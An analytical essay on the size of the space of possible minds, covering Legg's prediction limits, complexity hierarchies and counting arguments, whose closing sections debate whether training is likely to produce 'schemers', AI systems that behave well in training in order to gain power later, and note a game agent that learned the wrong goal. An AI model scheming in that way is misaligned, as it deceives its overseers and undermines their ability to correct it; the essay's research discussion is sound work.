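In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence Yampolskiy borrows, proved a result about programs that predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The result holds even for programs with unlimited time and memory. A predictor sees the digits so far and guesses the next one. It *learns to predict* a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again.

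For every predictor, there is a sequence it gets wrong at every step. Each digit of the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess. If the predictor always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111 and so on. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing its guesses, so it needs to be only slightly longer than the predictor.

It follows that powerful predictors must be complex. Suppose a predictor p can learn every sequence that some program of n bits or fewer generates. The sequence that defeats p must then need a program of more than n bits. But that sequence takes only a few more bits to describe than p does, so p cannot be much shorter than n bits:

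K(p) > n − c

K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, and c is a constant that does not depend on p or n. Legg also shows that about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus another constant, are enough. His predictor stores a count of the programs of up to n bits that print digits forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough digits, then picks one whose output matches the digits seen so far and uses it to predict the next digit.

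For every n, there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although a slightly longer one can. Longer predictors can therefore always learn something that shorter ones cannot, which gives an infinite family whose members differ in ability even with unlimited time.

A programmer can also extend a predictor without losing any of its abilities. Suppose predictor A always guesses 0 and predictor B always guesses 1. A combined program can follow whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, and follow A if they are level. It learns every sequence that eventually becomes all 0s or all 1s, but it gets every digit of 101010... wrong. The programmer could add a third predictor for that sequence, but the new combination would fail on another sequence, and the programmer could repeat the process for ever.

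This resembles the favourite-number construction, since each step keeps the old program and adds one thing. A critic could still call the new ability trivial, because each step may add only one memorised sequence. The family that covers *every* sequence up to n bits is less open to that complaint.

Even so, the differences in that family have little practical importance. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence some program can compute using fewer than 2^n steps for the nth digit, once n is large enough. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. Only sequences that are, in his words, "practically impossible to compute" require a complex predictor. But the short predictor is also impractical, since guessing the digit after the first 50 could take about 5 × 10^30 steps.

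Differences between predictors matter more when time and memory are short. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) develops predictors that need little memory, some of which are also fast. Their error rate falls towards zero on many kinds of structured sequence. The paper also describes a trade-off between a predictor's efficiency and the range of sequences it covers.

Nobody could identify the most powerful members of Legg's family by proof. If n is large enough, no consistent set of axioms can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to n bits. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one about such a predictor, and then print the predictor. This program would be only about log₂ n bits long, plus a constant, but the predictor it printed would have to be nearly n bits long. Legg estimates that the limit for reasonable axioms is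 around n = 1,000. By contrast, anybody can write down M_1000 by changing one number.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a universal predictor, which is reliable for every computable source of data. It is a weighted mixture of all computable predictors. No program can compute the whole mixture, so it would not appear on a list of mind designs.

### What more time makes possible

Yampolskiy suggests classifying minds by the problems they can solve efficiently, as complexity theory classifies machines. In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), Hartmanis and Stearns sorted sequences of 0s and 1s by how quickly a Turing machine can print them. A sequence belongs to the class for a time limit T if some machine prints its first n digits within T(n) steps, for every n.

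Their time hierarchy theorem shows that raising the time limit from T to U makes new sequences possible if U grows faster than the square of T, so that T(n)²/U(n) approaches 0 as n increases. For example, machines can print some sequences within n⁵ steps that they cannot print within n² steps, because (n²)²/n⁵ is 1/n, which approaches 0. Doubling the exponent and adding 1 each time gives an endless series of limits, n², n⁵, n¹¹, n²³ and so on, each of which allows sequences that the previous one does not.

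The proof constructs a sequence that no machine can print within the time limit T. A new machine works through a list of all the machines that keep to that limit. It simulates the first until it finds a digit whose opposite it can print in the same place, then does the same with the second, and so on, so its sequence differs from every sequence on the list. The new machine needs the longer limit because simulating a machine takes longer than running it.

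Hartmanis and Stearns allowed for a simulation that takes up to the square of the original time. *On the Existence of Weak One-Way Functions* (2016) uses a faster method in its version of the proof, which simulates t steps in roughly t log t steps. With that method, a limit of n³ steps is enough to let machines solve problems that they can't solve within n² steps. Both versions need limits that a machine can keep track of as it runs, such as n², 2^n and most other familiar functions. For some artificial limits, even an enormous increase in time doesn't let machines solve any more problems.

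This theorem does not show that members of the delay family differ in ability. If the delays are idle steps, D_9 takes ten steps for every one that D_0 takes, however long the problem is. The linear speed-up theorem, from the same paper, shows that if one machine can print a sequence within T(n) steps, another can print it within any fixed fraction of T(n), such as a tenth. Multiplying a time limit by a constant therefore does not change which sequences machines can print within it.

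A machine can be made faster by putting more on each square of its tape. If the tape contains only 0s and 1s, a new machine can use four symbols that stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. With some extra internal memory, it can then do two of the old machine's steps in one. Doing this four times makes the machine 16 times as fast, but it then needs 65,536 symbols instead of 2, and a much larger table of instructions. The new machine is also allowed to print several digits on one square, since otherwise it would need at least n steps to print n digits.

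So the work of D_0, D_9 and the mind that waits a billion steps all belongs to the same class. A delay could move a mind into a different class only if it grew with the problem. If a mind waited n steps after each working step on a problem n digits long, its slowdown would exceed any constant factor once the problem was long enough.

The speed-up theorem assumes that adding new symbols takes no extra time. Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) studied a simple programming language in which this assumption fails, and proved that multiplying the running time by 232 allows programs to solve more problems. They argue in *Computational complexity via programming languages* (2000) that such results bring the theory closer to practical programming. In their language, rewriting a program cannot always make up for a 232-fold slowdown, but the slower members of the delay family still gain no new abilities.

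### What more reading heads make possible

The theorem that most resembles the sensor construction is about finite-state machines with several reading heads. The heads all start at the beginning of the same string, and each can move forward independently but never back. Arnold Rosenberg claimed in 1966 that each extra head lets these machines do more, but Robert Floyd pointed out that Rosenberg's proof was incomplete. *k + 1 Heads Are Better than k* (Yao and Rivest, 1978) gave a full proof.

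Their task is to check whether, in a list of words made of 0s and 1s, the first word matches the last, the second matches the second-last, and so on towards the middle. The list 01, 110, 110, 01 passes, and contains two matched pairs. The words can be of any length, so the machine cannot just store them. Yao and Rivest proved that a machine with k heads can check a list of b pairs if and only if b is at most k(k − 1)/2.

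| Heads | Most pairs a machine can check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 |

Two heads can check one pair by moving along both words together, but they cannot check two pairs. To compare the outer words, one head has to go to the last word, and it cannot then return to the middle. If the heads compare the middle words first, both will have passed the first word. Each set of two heads can therefore compare only one pair of words, and k heads form k(k − 1)/2 such sets.

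With three heads, the machine can check three pairs of words. One head moves through the fifth and sixth words while the other two wait at the second and first. The machine compares the fifth word with the second and the sixth with the first. The two waiting heads then move to the third and fourth words, and the machine compares those.

If there are more pairs than sets of two heads, the machine never reads both words of some pair at the same time. Yao and Rivest use this to construct a wrong list that the machine accepts. When the words are long enough, there are far more correct lists than rough patterns of head movement, so at least two correct lists must have the same pattern and differ only in the pair that the machine never compares. Swapping one word of that pair between the two lists produces a wrong list. The machine accepts it because at every moment it behaves as it did on one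 of the correct lists.

If heads can also move backwards, two of them can check any fixed number of pairs by returning to the start each time. But k + 1 such heads can still do some tasks that k cannot (Holzer, Kutrib and Malcher, 2009, *Multi-Head Finite Automata*). However many heads they have, these machines can do only what a Turing machine can do when its working memory grows with the logarithm of the string's length, which is a fairly modest limit. Each head acts as a small extra memory because its position is a number, which takes about 20 bits to write down for a string of a million symbols.

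Extra heads do not enlarge what a Turing machine can compute, because it can write down what it has read. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that extra heads on a tape do not change the time classes they defined either. They replaced a two-headed tape with three single-headed tapes, which takes at most four times as many steps, and the speed-up theorem removes the factor of four. A machine with one tape and one head can do the same work in at most the square of the time. Vitanyi states in *On the power of real-time Turing machines under varying specifications* that the number of heads and tapes does matter under the stricter requirement of working in real time.

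This leaves little support for the sensor family, whose members share one controlling design. A finite-state machine needs a different table of instructions for each number of heads, so its design changes when it gains a head. A defender might count as the shared design one general program that could produce the right table for any number of heads, but a machine able to run that program would probably have a writable memory, and could then check the words with a single head. The heads also all read the same string, whereas a new sensor may detect information that the old ones could not.

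### Building the family from minds

Legg's result comes closest to being about minds. He points out that a program that learns from rewards must predict which actions will bring them, so a very powerful learner must also be complex. He draws a conclusion about the mathematical analysis of "intelligent systems in general", but does not count such systems.

His method can nevertheless replace the favourite-number argument. Suppose a mind is a program that always produces a guess when asked for the next digit of a sequence. Then there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. Reversing its first guess would not help, because the sequence depends on the guesses it finally gives. A programmer can add a predictor for that sequence and have the new program follow whichever has made fewer mistakes, the old mind or the predictor. The new program is still a mind, and it can learn every sequence the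 old one could and at least one more. Repeating this produces an infinite family.

The new family also avoids a weakness of the old one, in which M_5 can become M_6 by changing its favourite number, so the two may be states of a single mind. A mind with a blind spot cannot lose it no matter how long it studies the sequence, because Legg's definition already allows for everything the program learns from the digits. Only a change to the program or outside help would remove it. The two designs therefore differ in what they can learn, not just in what they know.

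The triviality objection therefore does not apply to every infinite family, but it still applies to Yampolskiy's three. M_5 and M_900 can learn the same sequences, idle steps do not help the delayed minds solve anything new, and B_900 may have 900 copies of the same thermometer. Switching to Legg's predictors provides a better argument for the same conclusion but does not repair the original arguments.

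Ranking minds by the tasks they can do also leaves out much of what people care about in a mind. Two minds could contain the same predictor, with one using it to protect a forest and the other to sell the timber. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and suggests that consciousness may have no important effect on behaviour. If both claims are right, two minds could perform equally on every test of prediction but have completely different values and experience. Adding a predictor for one obscure sequence might also leave a mind's character unchanged.

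Nobody could build most of these machines either. Physics limits any machine's memory, and a predictor that covers every sequence up to n bits needs nearly n bits itself, so only finitely many values of n are possible. Running time would be a problem at much smaller values of n. Even for n = 100, Legg's predictor has to run about 2.5 × 10^30 programs side by side.

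## What an infinite count says about typical minds

Showing that there are infinitely many minds of some kind doesn't show that they are common. Infinitely many whole numbers end in 7, for example, but most do not. Several authors have nevertheless drawn conclusions about typical minds from the size of the space of possible minds.

Yampolskiy writes that human minds are "only a small constant size subset" of possible minds, which implies that most possible minds are not human. He thinks the same could be said of dog minds, bug minds and all animal minds together. In a later paper, Ziesche and Yampolskiy conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than ours. In his 2008 essay on mind design space, Yudkowsky warns against claims about *all* minds because so many minds could prove them wrong.

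### Whether the number of human minds is fixed

Yampolskiy is describing a space of possible minds, so it should be compared with the set of possible human minds rather than the finite number of humans who have ever lived. Suppose a programmer uploads a woman whose favourite number is 5, then makes copies whose favourite numbers are 6, 7, 8 and so on. Every copy has her memories and her sense of humour. The step that makes the set of minds infinite therefore makes the set of human-like minds infinite too.

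A limit on memory would avoid this. If a human mind has to fit inside a human brain, there are only finitely many possible human minds. But the limit has to apply only to humans, because limiting the memory of every mind would make the entire number family finite.

With that limit, human minds really are a vanishing share of the total, because any list of all minds has only finitely many human ones, and after the last of them their share of the list so far shrinks towards zero. The same is true of any other finite set, however large, including all the programs that fit into the 10^122 bits that dark energy may allow. Nearly all the programs on an endless list are longer than that, so by this reasoning nobody could ever build a typical mind.

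### Fractions of an endless list

When two kinds of mind are both infinitely numerous, each kind's share depends on the order in which the minds are listed. The cosmologist Alan Guth, in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, illustrates the problem with the fraction of whole numbers that are odd. In the usual order, it is a half. He then rearranges the numbers so that two odd ones come before each even one. Every number still appears exactly once, but now two-thirds of the list is odd, and other arrangements give other fractions.

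| Arrangement | Start of the list | Share of odd numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1/2 |
| Two odd, then one even | 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 | 2/3 |
| One odd, then nine even | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1/10 |

The proportion of minds of a given kind in an infinite list can depend on the order of the list. Suppose one infinite family consists of human uploads and another of simulated octopuses. Half the minds are human if we list the two families alternately, but only a tenth are if we list nine octopuses after each human, even though both lists contain the same minds.

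Picking a mind at random does not identify a typical one, because a fair pick would give every mind the same probability, and those probabilities could not add up to 1. Their sum would be zero if each were zero, and more than 1 if each were above zero. Vanchurin (2014), in *The Continuum of Discrete Trajectories in Eternal Inflation*, traces this problem to countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a list of separate outcomes, even an endless one, is the sum of their individual probabilities. Giving up the rule removes the contradiction, but someone would still have to decide how much probability to give human minds.

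Cosmologists worry about this because some theories of the early universe imply that space keeps producing separate "pocket universes" without end. To say what fraction of them have some property, cosmologists must cut the list off somewhere. One seemingly natural method is to count only those that exist by a particular time. On one way of measuring time, the number of pocket universes grows by a factor of e^(10^37) every second, so nearly all of them have only just formed at the cut-off. Guth shows that this makes it extremely unlikely that the visible universe contains a civilisation even one second more advanced than ours. He takes this as a sign that the cut-off is wrong.

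Limiting programs to a maximum length also skews the population, because a typical string is about as long as the limit allows, whatever the limit is. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so just over half of all strings with at most L bits have exactly L bits.

### Whether most minds are cleverer than people

Ziesche and Yampolskiy treat minds as cognitive algorithms, note that human minds can perform only a limited number of these, and conclude that most minds are more intelligent than human ones. They give this argument in one sentence, which they repeat in a journal article, *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds* (2017).

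At best, this shows that most algorithms are beyond human capacity, not that they are more intelligent than we are. A mind could have a favourite number too long for any human to memorise and be unintelligent in every other way. Varying only the favourite number also gives infinitely many minds at any level of ability that some mind has. So if any possible minds are less intelligent than we are, infinitely many are, and the size of the whole space doesn't determine whether less intelligent or more intelligent minds are the majority.

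A limit on length gives the fraction a definite value, but it gives more weight to simple minds, whether or not they are clever. Suppose a machine reads each program only up to an end marker, and call the part it reads the core. Among strings of 1,000 bits, a 100-bit core leaves 900 bits free, so it appears in 2^900 strings. A 120-bit core appears in only 2^880, so the shorter core appears in 2^20, or about a million, times as many strings.

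Longer cores may partly make up for this by being more numerous. For instance, there might be a million 120-bit cores for every 100-bit core. But there is a limit, because no string begins with two different cores. A core of c bits begins 1 in every 2^c of the strings long enough to contain it, and the shares of all the cores add up to at most 1. The combined share of cores longer than c bits must therefore approach zero as c increases. If the length limit is high enough, nearly all the minds in the count have cores shorter than some fixed length, which depends on the machine.

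Short programs can be intelligent. Legg's short predictor can learn an enormous range of sequences, and Yampolskiy notes that a mind with infinite computing resources could solve any problem by brute force. Some short programs might outperform every human if given unlimited time, but be useless if they had to answer within an hour. Whether Ziesche and Yampolskiy's conclusion is true could therefore depend on the time limit.

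Tossing a coin to choose each bit until the core is complete also favours short programs, without setting a maximum length. A particular 100-bit core then has a probability of 1 in 2^100, again 2^20 times that of a particular 120-bit core. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, points out that AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner, weights possible environments this way. Gyges finds it ironic that Yudkowsky mentions AIXI in his essay on the vastness of mind design space, because AIXI puts almost all its weight on simple environments, out of infinitely many.

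### Yudkowsky's trillion bits

Yudkowsky avoids the problems of infinity by considering only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. He writes that any claim that *all* these minds have some property has 2^(10^12) chances to be false, while a claim that *at least one* has it gets as many chances to be true. That number has about 300 billion digits.

Other versions of the argument use smaller numbers. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* starts from a billion yes-or-no design choices, and Gyges quotes a web page that uses a million bits. Even a million bits can form so many different strings that their number has about 300,000 digits.

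The word "chances" suggests independent trials, but most of these minds are not independent. If each mind had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a rule, some mind among 2^(10^12) would almost certainly break it. But with a limit of a trillion bits, a 1,000-bit core has at least 2^(10^12 − 1,000) padded versions, and they all do the same thing. They provide only one test of the claim that every mind can learn to count, because either all of them can or none can. Members of the number family do differ from one another, but they also pass or fail together on any claim unrelated to favourite numbers.

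Some claims are true of all possible minds. If minds are programs, Turing's proof means that no mind can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. This holds for all 2^(10^12) programs that are a trillion bits long. Yudkowsky allows for such cases, since he says only that the space of possible minds contains one with almost any logically consistent property.

He also replies, rightly, that one real exception is enough to refute a claim about all minds, an argument that doesn't depend on large numbers. If a philosopher says that every intelligent being wants to survive, a single program that plans brilliantly and doesn't mind being switched off would prove her wrong, even if such programs were extremely rare. Arbital accepts that people can still ask what most minds are like, and adds that if most minds have a property we dislike, we may be able to find an unusual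 design without it. But somebody still has to show that the exception is possible, because having many candidates gives us a reason to look for one without proving that it exists.

Gyges agrees that the size of a space might help show what is possible in principle, but objects to using it to predict what people will build. Engineers start from existing systems and human-produced data, so they don't draw minds at random. Gyges compares the mistake to a creationist argument that evolution could never find a working protein because almost all possible proteins are useless. Evolution can modify existing proteins rather than assembling each one from scratch. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so modifying one to get the other is fairly easy.

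This criticism applies better to some of Yudkowsky's other writing than to the trillion-bit passage, which makes claims about all minds or some minds. Gyges argues that Yudkowsky also reasons about random draws, citing a 2013 post in which Yudkowsky discusses what a superintelligence with a "randomly generated" goal would do.

### Counting arguments about trained AI systems

A similar dispute concerns AI systems that people actually train. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights so that it does better on a set of examples. Many different settings of the weights would do equally well on those examples, so researchers want to know which kind of network training is likely to produce.

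In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the term "schemers" for systems that behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. He thinks some version of a counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for expecting them. A very wide range of goals could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas a system that does well without scheming needs a more specific goal, so there are "more" schemers that training could produce. But Carlsmith warns that training actively selects some networks over others, which could quickly outweigh the count.

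Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 ways of answering every question get the 992 examples right. Almost all of these give wrong answers to new questions. A counting argument would predict that the network memorises its examples and fails on everything else, but in practice such networks learn to handle new sums.

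Researchers have deliberately made networks that memorise their training data and fail on new examples, by rewarding them for doing badly on new examples, but ordinary training rarely produces such networks. Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's mistake on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. They put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less.

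Critics replied that the parody should count settings of a network's weights, which are what training searches through, rather than functions, meaning complete sets of answers. A simple function leaves many weights free to vary, so many more settings produce it, just as a short core has more padded versions. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin".

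This reply undermines the parody but does not show that training favours schemers. Whether it does now depends on whether schemers are simple. Carlsmith mentions the argument that they could be, because a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. Belrose and Pope respond that "simple" is ambiguous, and that scheming seems to require long chains of reasoning that would be hard to implement in the networks that training favours.

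Another commenter on their essay doubts that counting adds anything once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, most possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. The commenter also cites an experiment with a program trained on a video game to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though an astronomical number of stranger goals would also have fitted the new examples.

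Byrnes thinks we can learn little from examples like this about a capable schemer, which would give the right answers in training whatever its real goal was. He accepts that such scheming is far beyond a program that plays a simple video game. So the experiment is good evidence about how training shapes simple goals, but it doesn't test the case that worries him.

### Measuring how much space a network occupies

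Researchers can now estimate some of the weights instead of assuming them. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how likely randomly chosen settings are to behave almost exactly like a particular trained network. For a small language model, they put the probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They also found that networks that had memorised their training examples and did badly on new ones occupied smaller regions of the space of settings. This fits the view that simple functions occupy larger regions, which makes training more likely to find them.

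Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, came close to counting how many settings of a network's weights give each level of accuracy. They studied networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, and so 2^75,958 possible settings, which is too many to check. They instead used a random walk that becomes less likely to revisit a level of accuracy the more often it has been there. The penalty each level needs for the walk to visit all levels equally often shows how common that level is.

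Pakman and colleagues then compared ordinary training with picking a network's settings at random until it classified every training image correctly. Ordinary training generally produced networks that did better on new images, but its advantage tended to shrink as the number of training images rose from 30 to 600. The study used small networks that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, so its results do not show what share of the possible settings of a large AI system would produce schemers.

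Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats counting as only part of the question. It notes that many goals fit the rewards a system receives in training, and that the biases of the learning process determine which of those goals carry over to new situations.

People still disagree about what to conclude when those biases are poorly understood. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats its options equally,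 but "random" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a method.

A commenter on the essay objected that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of all goals under almost any reasonable way of describing them. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and answered with an example from biology. Of all possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Evolution has nevertheless produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. The author thinks counting deserves some weight, but less the further it is from how people train AI systems.
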